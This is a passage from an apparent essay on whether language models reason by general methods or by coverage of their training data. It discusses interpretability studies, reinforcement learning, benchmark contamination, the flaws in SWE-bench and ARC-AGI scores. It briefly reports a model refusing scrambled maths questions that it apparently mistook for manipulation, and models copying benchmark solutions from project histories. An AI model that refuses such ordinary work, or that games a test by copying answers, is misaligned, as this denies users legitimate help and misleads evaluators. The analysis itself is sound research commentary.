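*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. One path estimated that the answer was near 92. Another used a memorised fact, that adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done this, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

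The memorised fact was active when the model predicted the end of an astronomical observation that began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes, and when it had to work out the year, 1995, in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. When the researchers replaced "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" inside the model, the predicted year became 1998. So the model does look something up, but it uses the same entry in texts that have almost nothing in common. This is more general than Chollet's picture of fetching a template for a familiar kind of problem.

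Partial methods of addition break down on longer sums. A language model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to work out each carry before it has written the columns to the right. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that models worked out the carry from the next column alone. That column isn't always enough. In both 268 + 331 and 268 + 333, the tens digits add up to 9, but only the second sum carries into the hundreds. The next column leaves the carry undecided 10% of the time when adding two random numbers and 20% of the time when adding three. The models' method worked fairly well for two numbers and failed for more.

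Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found something less crude when a small Qwen3 model added three ten-digit numbers. There are far too many such sums to memorise. The model seemed to keep a running estimate of the carry as a continuous quantity, which for the hundreds column is

(sum of the tens column)/10 + (sum of the units column)/100.

The carry is the whole-number part. For the two sums above, the estimates would be 0.99 and 1.01, so a little noise inside the model could make it carry when it shouldn't. This explains why its wrong answers are so often off by exactly one. The researchers could also correct many of the errors using information already inside the model. A wrong answer here shows that the model's method is imprecise, not that it lacks a general one.

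Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model answers a factual question, the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model had a shortcut linking Dallas directly to Austin, but it also identified Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed to Sacramento. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports similar mixtures of sequential steps and parallel shortcuts.

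### Good predictions from a bad map

A model can predict very well from a set of partial rules without understanding the subject. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions had streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist. The models' route-finding also broke down when the researchers forced detours.

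Making legal moves is weak evidence that a model has learned how a game works, because legal moves can be easy to find. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, where the only rule is not to drop a disc into a full column. A program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Their own test compares whole continuations. For example, a model of street routes should allow the same onward journeys after two routes if and only if both end at the same junction. A model trained on artificial games of Othello did recover the rules, so failure on this test isn't inevitable.

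A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It was accurate even for solar systems it had not seen, so it can't have been repeating stored orbits. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's law, in which the force falls with the square of the distance, should have picked this up easily. Its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted with training sets as large as 20 billion tokens, so more data of the same kind may not help.

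This is a demanding test. Johannes Kepler didn't have Newton's law, but he predicted orbits very accurately and had not simply memorised them. The test is still relevant to Byrnes's question about building new sciences, because a new science requires going from good predictions to a reusable law. The transformers in these experiments were trained only on orbits or taxi rides. A language model is also trained on physics textbooks, which makes it more capable but makes it harder to tell whether it could have found the law itself.

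### Tracing answers to documents

The surest way to learn whether a document mattered to an answer would be to train the model again without it. This is far too expensive to do for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with *influence functions*. In outline, the influence of a document d on an answer q is

g(q) · H⁻¹ g(d),

where g(d) is the direction in which the document pushes the weights, g(q) is the direction that would make the answer more likely, and H allows for how strongly the rest of the training text resists each change. A large positive number means that the document made the answer more likely.

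*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used this method to compare factual questions with simple mathematical ones. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they were mostly different for each question. For mathematical questions, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the results of the intermediate steps. The same documents tended to matter for many questions of one type, and they often showed how to do that type of calculation in formulas or code. For example, a page on finding the slope of a line would help with any pair of points.

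This is good evidence that the models were applying methods they had read about, at least in simple mathematics. It doesn't show that they invented any. The researchers could search only a sample of the training text, so some of the answers they didn't find may have been in the rest.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tests a related idea by changing the training text, so it doesn't need to estimate influence. Models that first trained on abstract, rule-generated data then learned the usual language, code or mathematics better. The early data contained no facts that could have helped, so the models probably carried over some general skill at handling information.

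### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning might take a model beyond the methods in its training text. To find out whether it does, researchers compare a model with its *base model*, the version from before this training. They use a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is

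1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable on a single attempt while narrowing the range of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average success on a single attempt rises from 26% to 45%. But with 64 attempts per problem, the base model would solve 86% of such problems on average, and the trained model only 53%.

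Reinforcement learning sometimes seems to bring out abilities that a base model already has. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), which summarises the dispute, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts. Other researchers found that base models already had habits such as checking and backtracking. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

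*What Broke & Why* (2026) states more bluntly that this training "does not expand" what a model can do. Its evidence is a Qwen3 model whose success rate on a single attempt rose by 2.1 points, while its success rate within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. If the test had 30 problems, that fall amounts to one problem, which is weak support for such a general conclusion.

A plausible reason for the limit is that when every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point and argues that training on problems in a controlled order can overcome the difficulty. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes another solution, training the model on a stronger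 model's answers. Longer training may also help. In the study of the 29 problems, another 2,000 training steps after progress seemed to have stopped raised accuracy from 30% to about 41%, and the researchers concluded that sustained training can modestly improve reasoning.

I would be wrong, however, to treat greater reliability as a minor gain.

Suppose a task has 50 steps, each familiar to the model, but the task as a whole is effectively new to it. A mistake in any step ruins the task. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed about once in 70,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time.

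*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found this sort of effect in agents that use tools to look things up. The researchers varied the number of attempts and the number of rounds of tool use allowed. The trained agent's lead over its base model grew with more attempts, the opposite of the result in mathematics. Training had shifted the agent towards strategies the base model already had, and most of the improvement was in how it used what it retrieved.

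Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, examined the internals of small models as they learned noughts and crosses by reinforcement learning. After training, the models chose the best move between 27% and 76% of the time, up from at most 8%. Training made them rely more on things already visible in the prompt, such as how far the game had progressed, without adding or removing information about the game's concepts. The best model made matching moves on rotated or reflected versions of a board just over half the time, whether or not it had trained on that family of boards. This looks more like partial rules than a table of positions or a full grasp of the game.

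The dispute is partly about what counts as a problem the base model could already solve. A language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts any base model would eventually write any proof. Saying that a model could already solve a problem therefore means little without stating how many attempts it gets and who picks out the right one.

### Learning the steps instead of the solutions

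Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, offer an explanation of how a model could solve problems whose solutions it has never seen. It applies when each new token depends only on the last c tokens, where c is small. Every passage of c tokens is then a point on a map called a *de Bruijn graph*. An arrow leads from one point to another if adding a token to the end of the first passage and dropping its oldest token produces the second. With c = 2, adding C to AB leads to BC. A complete piece of reasoning is a route through the map.

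There can be vastly more routes than arrows. Take a simplified map with 20 stages and two points at each, where both points lead to both points of the next stage. It has 4 × 19 = 76 arrows but 2²⁰ routes, or about a million. Nadgir and colleagues prove that the number of random routes a learner needs to see, on average, before it has met every arrow in all but a share ε of the routes is at most

(number of arrows)/ε.

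For 95% of the million routes, that is 76/0.05 = 1,520 examples. In experiments, transformers trained on as few as one in 10¹¹ of the routes could reproduce more than 95% of them.

The researchers also taught a small language model to solve equations. When it wrote out the current equation after every operation, it got 97.3% right. When it wrote only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", it got 58.7%, hardly better than the 56.4% it got with no working. Writing the equation down makes the next step depend only on the latest line. But an error in that line carries through to the answer, and the models that wrote every equation were less robust when the researchers inserted random operations.

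Larger models also seem to reason in local steps. Qwen3-14B kept about 75% of its usual accuracy on school mathematics problems when it was given only the question and the last 70 tokens of its working, which was normally nearly 1,000 tokens long. When it was given 70 tokens picked at random from its earlier working instead, it solved none of the problems.

The coverage argument then depends on whether the training text contains the individual steps rather than whole solutions. The text might contain solutions to almost none of a field's problems but still contain nearly every step, and recombining the steps would then solve problems that are new by any ordinary standard. But the theory doesn't cover solutions that need a step missing from the training text, which is the case that concerns Heninger and Byrnes. The steps also have to be plain in the text, since the transformers needed many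 more examples when the researchers disguised the same routes by relabelling the tokens differently at different positions. The equation-solver's accuracy fell once problems needed more than 12 operations, the most it had seen in training.

### What outsiders can't examine

Researchers outside the companies that make the largest commercial models can use almost none of these methods on them. Switching off units requires the weights, and tracing an answer to documents requires the training text as well. Determining whether reinforcement learning added an ability requires the base model, which companies often do not release.

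Companies can look inside their own models, but they can't see everything. Lindsey and colleagues studied one of Anthropic's smaller models, from 2024, through a simplified copy that doesn't match it perfectly. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that the company's developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

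Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. Changing the training settings can give two small networks different ways to add, so a model with far more weights and far more reinforcement learning may well have methods that nobody has found in open models. It may also have memorised far more. A proof from such a model could come from a general method, thousands of partial rules or a partly memorised paper, and outsiders can currently judge which only from the proof and earlier publications.

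## What a benchmark score can and cannot show

Outsiders who can't examine a model's weights usually judge it by its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers.

### From a score to an ability

A score helps to decide between two explanations only if they predict different scores. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a model works by general procedures and that it relies on coverage, succeeding only at covered tasks. The observer sets a fresh test. A model with general procedures would pass it with probability 0.9, and a model relying on coverage with probability 0.1. If the model passes, the probability that it has general procedures rises from 50% to

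0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the questions leaked into the training data, and that a model relying on coverage would pass a leaked test with probability 0.9. Its overall chance of passing is now

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34,

and the same pass raises the probability of general procedures only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.34) ≈ 73%. If the questions had certainly leaked, both models would pass equally often and the observer would learn nothing. Adding more questions wouldn't help much, because a thousand questions posted on one website tend to leak together.

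### Looking for leaked questions

The most direct check is to search the training data, but most developers keep it secret. The developers of the model Olmo 3 published theirs. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark. But a model can train on a question without remembering the answer, and the copies seem to have helped only a little. An earlier stage of training, whose data contained no copies, had already raised the score from 18% to 28.4%, and the reinforcement learning raised it to 32.9%.

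Filters that look for shared runs of words also often miss reworded questions, as *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) notes.

When the training data is secret, researchers can search the web for text a model might have been trained on. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They counted a question as contaminated if the top five search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this rule, 13.8% were contaminated. They also estimated, without measuring it, that contamination raised scores by about four percentage points. They got this figure by multiplying the models' accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, so it would have been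 the same even if no model had gained anything.

Testers can also check for memorisation without access to the training data, by hiding part of a question and asking the model to fill it in. Reddy and Karmakar tried this on six models, including GPT-4o. They hid one of the wrong answer options, told the model which option was right and asked for the hidden text. On average, the models reproduced it exactly 14% of the time. In a separate test, the models supplied a missing word from the question 47% of the time. Counting near matches for the options as well, Reddy and Karmakar concluded that 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorisation.

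That figure is probably far too high. The missing-word result was compared with a chance rate of 0.002%, the rate for a model choosing words at random. But anyone who knows English can complete "the heart pumps ___ around the body" without having read that sentence. Wrong options can be predictable too. If the visible ones are "I only", "II only" and "both I and II", the hidden one is likely to be "neither". A fairer comparison would measure how often models fill the gaps by ordinary guessing, using newly written questions that no model could have read.

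It is just as easy to read too much into an audit that finds nothing. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out roughly how many questions an audit needs. Let α be the share of questions that leaked. Let e be the gap between a detector's average reading on leaked questions and its average on clean ones, measured in standard deviations. An audit with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of noticing the leak needs about

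(2.49 / (α × e))²

questions. If a tenth of the questions leaked and e is 0.5, that is about 2,500. One popular benchmark takes its questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that provides only 30 a year. With the same detector, an audit of 30 questions would be likely to notice a leak only if about nine-tenths of them had leaked. Shihab and colleagues found that the formula is unreliable for small tests, so these figures are only a rough guide. They also report that in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), which covered 25 models, only 201 of 335 audit results were correct.

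Reinforcement learning makes it harder to detect that benchmark questions have leaked to a model. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ten detection methods on models that had deliberately been given half the questions from several benchmarks, and found that later reinforcement learning concealed the leak. Questions can also leak during reinforcement learning itself. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced what was, to the researchers' knowledge, the first benchmark for detecting such leaks.

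### Changing the questions

Testers can also alter the questions so that a memorised answer is less useful. The best-known example is GSM-Symbolic, introduced by Mirzadeh and colleagues in 2024. They took 100 of the GSM8K school problems and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions. They also added irrelevant remarks to problems. In the problem about the class of 30 students, such a remark might be that four of the 12-year-olds wear glasses. These additions lowered accuracy by up to 65%. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) recounts that Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that the models matched patterns and did not really reason.

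The first of these results has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the same models again and found a statistically significant change in only eight. One difficulty is that there were only 100 original questions. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or four percentage points, so a drop of a few points could be luck. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers. After allowing for that, the drop was no longer significant in half of the eight models. One small model, phi-2, stopped showing a significant drop when it could write a program to do the sums, so it probably had the right method and made mistakes in the arithmetic. Only two of the models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, however,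 and Długosz and colleagues didn't re-examine the irrelevant remarks.

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the same 100 problems, including by adding irrelevant sentences. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, scored 98% on the unaltered problems and about 97% on those with irrelevant sentences, with heavily altered problems given more weight. The older GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68%. So the weakness was real, but better models have mostly overcome it. Golsefid also attributes part of the drop in earlier models to memorisation, citing GSM1k, a 2024 test of newly written school problems by Zhang and colleagues.

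Rewording problems gives similar results. In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) reworded each of 130 harder school problems in four ways, keeping the numbers and answers the same. GPT-5 scored 97.7% on the original problems and 96.9% on the reworded ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.1% and 96.4%. The worst-affected small model lost 11.5 points.

Scores differed much more between two sources of problems. Half the problems came from MATH, a famous public collection, and half were competition problems with the same difficulty rating that aren't in MATH. Claude Opus solved 94% of the MATH problems but only 57% of the others, while GPT-5 solved 98% and 97%. Claude may have been more familiar with MATH, but the other problems may also have been harder for it, since over half were about counting and probability, compared with 9% of the MATH problems.

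Rewording can change a problem by accident, too. One of the originals is about two dog walkers who earn the same for each dog, Denali with 16 dogs and Nate with 12. The ratio of Denali's pay to Nate's would be the same whether Denali took on 4x new dogs or took over x of Nate's, so

(16 + 4x) / 12 = (16 + x) / (12 − x),

which gives x = 5. In one of the new versions, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies, and the ratio compares her first editions with his signed copies. If Bob gives her y signed copies, she has no more first editions than before, unless the signed copies happen to be first editions too. The right-hand side should therefore be 16 / (12 − y), which makes the answer 8. The answer key still has 5, so a model that read the new version carefully would lose a mark.

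Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions, and the average accuracy of the six models they tested fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. It fell further, to 54.5%, when GPT-4o described the people and things in the questions instead of naming them. On law questions, these descriptions lowered accuracy by about 20 points, which Reddy and Karmakar took as evidence that the models depended on familiar wording. But there were only about 17 law questions, and a small change of wording can change the answer to a legal question. GPT-4o's own accuracy on the reworded questions rose by nine points, perhaps because it had written them.

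In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered questions much more drastically. They scrambled the AIME questions from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid, and told the models how to undo each change. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while some of the smaller models with published weights lost around half their accuracy. The leading models of spring 2026 evidently didn't depend on how a question looked. But they may have seen the original questions before, in which case they could recall the answers after unscrambling the text.

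A stricter check also changes the result. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) describes a test in which models predict a short program's output. GPT-5.2 was right on 99.1% of the original questions. When researchers kept the programs but changed the inputs, it scored −19.5 on their measure of robustness, where zero means no change in accuracy. GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, was more robust. Of these results, this one fits the coverage view best, because a model that really traced each program should also handle a different input. It isn't conclusive, since some of the new inputs may be harder to trace.

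Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, looked for memorisation in eight open code models across 19 benchmarks. They altered each prompt in small steps that a person would hardly notice, and recorded the largest fall in answer quality from one step to the next. They reasoned that memorised answers should get worse suddenly, while a general skill should decline gradually. The largest falls, up to 0.8, came from StarCoder on benchmarks such as APPS. This is consistent with memorisation, because StarCoder's training data included APPS. But two benchmarks that researchers often suspect of having leaked into training data showed little sign of memorisation. The falls were between 0.2 and 0.4 on Defects4J, a set of real programming bugs, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a set of security flaws. The models may have learned general lessons from this material. A fall can also be small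 because the model's answers were poor to begin with.

### Fresh questions of a familiar type

A question written after a model's training ended can't be in its training data. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* used the 2025 AIME questions because they were unlikely to be in its models' training data. The protection lasts only until developers train the next model. It also fails if the model can search the web during the test, because the model may find the questions and answers there.

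Private questions stay out of training data for longer. OpenAI now favours tests like its own GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. This is expensive, and outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes. The secrecy is also imperfect, because anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet usually has to send the questions to its developer.

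Even a perfectly kept secret doesn't make a question new in the sense that matters to the coverage argument. Suppose a teacher writes 100 problems tonight about fractions of a class and locks them in a drawer. No model has seen them, but the training text contains a great many close variants of each. The opening example assumed that a model relying on coverage would pass a fresh test with probability 0.1. On the teacher's problems it might pass with probability 0.8, and a pass would then raise the probability of general procedures from 50% to only

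0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

Questions that haven't leaked into the training data but are of a familiar type can therefore be almost useless for judging whether a model can handle new tasks, although they may be a good guide to how well it will do a familiar job. This is why ARC and tests set in invented worlds are designed to avoid familiar types of question as well as leaked ones.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

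A benchmark can also fail to measure the ability it is supposed to measure. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether models could do software engineering. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model reads a description of a fault and edits the code, and it succeeds if the edited code passes hidden tests. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 by having programmers remove bad tasks from an earlier version. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

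The company had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced programmers reviewing each one. The reviewers found serious flaws in the hidden tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks. One task asked for a tool to read type hints, which are notes in a program about what kind of data it expects. The hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", but that name appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

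On these figures, at least 82 tasks were flawed, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so further improvement in programming could raise the score only slightly.

A model could still gain points by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had this parameter. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of the original fixes for some tasks, and in one case Gemini did so from the task's reference number alone.

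In a task like the one with the unmentioned function name, a pass suggests that the model remembered the fix or made a lucky guess, and a failure is almost no evidence of how well it programs. Leaks and bad tests make each other worse here, because a bad test gives higher scores to the models that remember the most.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. In separate reviews, AI agents supervised by humans found 200 broken tasks, and programmers found 249. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an online post about an independent audit, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

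The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the benchmark is sound, so at least seven of those 80 points must have come from broken tasks. The agents found tests lax enough to pass incomplete fixes in only 4.1% of the benchmark, so models probably passed other broken tasks by meeting unstated requirements, either by guessing the programmers' habits from the surrounding code or by remembering the fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

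The broken tasks make up at most about a third of the benchmark, too few to explain a rise of 57 points, so models clearly got much better at the sound tasks. The score can't show how much of that improvement came from better programming and how much from greater familiarity with the projects.

### What a failure can hide

Failures need the same care. In the opening example, a failure on the fresh test would lower the probability of general procedures from 50% to 10%. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that the test is broken and no model can pass it. A model with general procedures would then fail with probability

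0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37,

and a model relying on coverage with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93. After a failure, the probability of general procedures would be 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.93) ≈ 28%, nearly three times as high as before.

Sometimes the model never attempts the question. Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52% of its accuracy on average when Golikov and colleagues scrambled the AIME questions, mainly because it refused to answer. They suspect that its safety filters flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate it. When Długosz and colleagues changed the format of their example solutions, Meta's Llama 3 8B began returning many blank answers, apparently because it couldn't follow an unfamiliar layout and solve the problem at the same time.

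Marking can also go wrong. In Reddy and Karmakar's study, DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 29% on the original MMLU questions, where random guessing among four options gives 25%. It also never supplied the exact missing word, while the other five models did so at least half the time. The marking program's failure to find answers in the model's long replies seems a more likely cause than Reddy and Karmakar's explanation, an unusual kind of memorisation that keeps the ideas but loses the wording.

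Limits on tools and effort can hide ability too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about the research group's own runs of that benchmark, records a major upgrade in February 2026 to the tools, the testing environment and the amount of text that models could read and write. Scores rose significantly when the group retested key models. The models' weights hadn't changed, so some of their earlier failures had come from the test conditions. Golikov and colleagues marked an answer as wrong if a model reached a limit of 32,000 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that were working correctly but slowly.

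One failure in Golsefid's study is harder to interpret. Some questions had an impossible premise, which the models should have pointed out. The three larger models did so only 7% to 8% of the time and usually calculated a number instead. Microsoft's much smaller phi4-mini objected 47% of the time. A model that applied a familiar template without checking whether it made sense would behave like the larger models. But Golsefid had told every model to return a final number, and the larger models may have been better at following instructions. Repeating the questions while explicitly allowing the models to reply that there is no answer would help distinguish these explanations.

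## Tests built from tasks the model cannot have seen

A newly written problem about fractions of a class is a poor test of adaptability because the method for solving it is familiar. Several research groups have therefore tried to set tasks that require an unfamiliar method. The best-known attempt is ARC, a collection of puzzles Chollet published in 2019.

### How an ARC puzzle works

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The solver must find the one rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then sees a new first grid and has two attempts to produce the second with every cell the right colour.

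Suppose the first pair begins with a red square of four cells on the left and a blue bar of six cells on the right. In the second grid, only the blue bar remains, and it has dropped to the bottom edge. So far the rule could be to keep the blue shape, the one on the right, the bar or the biggest. The next pair begins with a green L of five cells on the left and a blue bar of two cells on the right, and ends with only the green L, at the bottom. Of these rules, only "keep the biggest" fits both pairs. The test grid has three shapes, with three, seven and four cells. Neither example had three shapes, but most people would drop the seven-cell shape to the bottom and delete the others.

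A solver has almost no chance of guessing the answer, since even a 3 × 3 grid in ten colours can be filled in 10⁹ ways. People wrote the puzzles by hand, gave each a different rule and kept the ones used for official scores private. Chollet and colleagues intended the puzzles to require only "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object or simple counting, which children usually have by the age of four. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every one.

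### The first two versions

GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The winner of a 2020 contest had already scored about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations, so simple search outperformed the language models for four years.

A 2024 contest entry reached 53.5% by test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on a puzzle's examples before the model answers. CompressARC, a network of only 76,000 weights, starts from random numbers and trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes. Neither system is a fixed model. Chollet and colleagues report that CompressARC solved 20% of the puzzles it tried. Its designers built some useful structure into it, but it had never seen any text or any other puzzle, so coverage can't explain those successes.

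OpenAI's o3 was the first language model to do well. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, tried it in December 2024. With six samples per puzzle, it scored 75.7% at about $26 a puzzle, compared with roughly $5 to pay a person for the same work. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5%, the result that partly changed Chollet's mind, at about $4,560 a puzzle.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but used rules with more steps, and people took about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept those that at least two of them could solve. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the puzzles refers to the group as a whole, and a single person might well score less. The best entry in the 2025 contest, which again used test-time training, scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81. When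 the company Poetiq put the same model inside a program that made it repeatedly refine its answers, the score rose to 54% and the cost to $31 a puzzle.

A year later, the leading models had nearly solved both versions. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the first and 95.8% on the second in November 2026. Ten models have the same score on the first, so the remaining mistakes may be due more to the puzzles than to the models.

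### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player has a few buttons and can sometimes click on a cell, but nobody explains what the buttons do or how to win. The first level is easy enough for the player to learn the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The foundation set up its own game studio so that the games would be new. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the designers avoided similarities to existing video games and left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They published only 25 of the 135 games, and most of the mechanics in the private games don't appear in the public ones. They also aimed to reject levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

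A model gets credit for learning quickly. Its score on a level is

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of moves it took and h is the number taken by a typical person who finished the level, with a cap on the credit for beating people. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only 1/15 of the total. A model that finished just the first level of every game, in twice as many moves as people, would therefore score (1/2)² × 1/15 ≈ 1.7%. At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

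Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that people can solve 100% again means that some people finished each game, not that each person finished them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester's score on the public games at about 48%.

Early failures often happened because the model didn't connect its discoveries. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one button turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never worked out that it had to line up the container first in order to copy the target picture. Models also made errors by drawing false analogies with something in their training data.

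Within months these failures had largely disappeared from the leading models, though not from smaller ones. The scores below are percentages from ARC Prize.

| Model | Date of result (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
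| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% in one that let it keep its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the notes Astra wrote as it played, in a shorthand it made up for each game. One was a plan to extend one coloured mechanism, retract another and then shorten the first. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer moves than the median person who finished the level. The foundation had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even in games the models could solve.

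The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or $340 a game. Human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

Astra's weights didn't change while it played, so whatever it learned about a game was in its context. This is good evidence that a fixed model can work out rules it wasn't given, provided the games were new to it.

### Whether practice spoils the test

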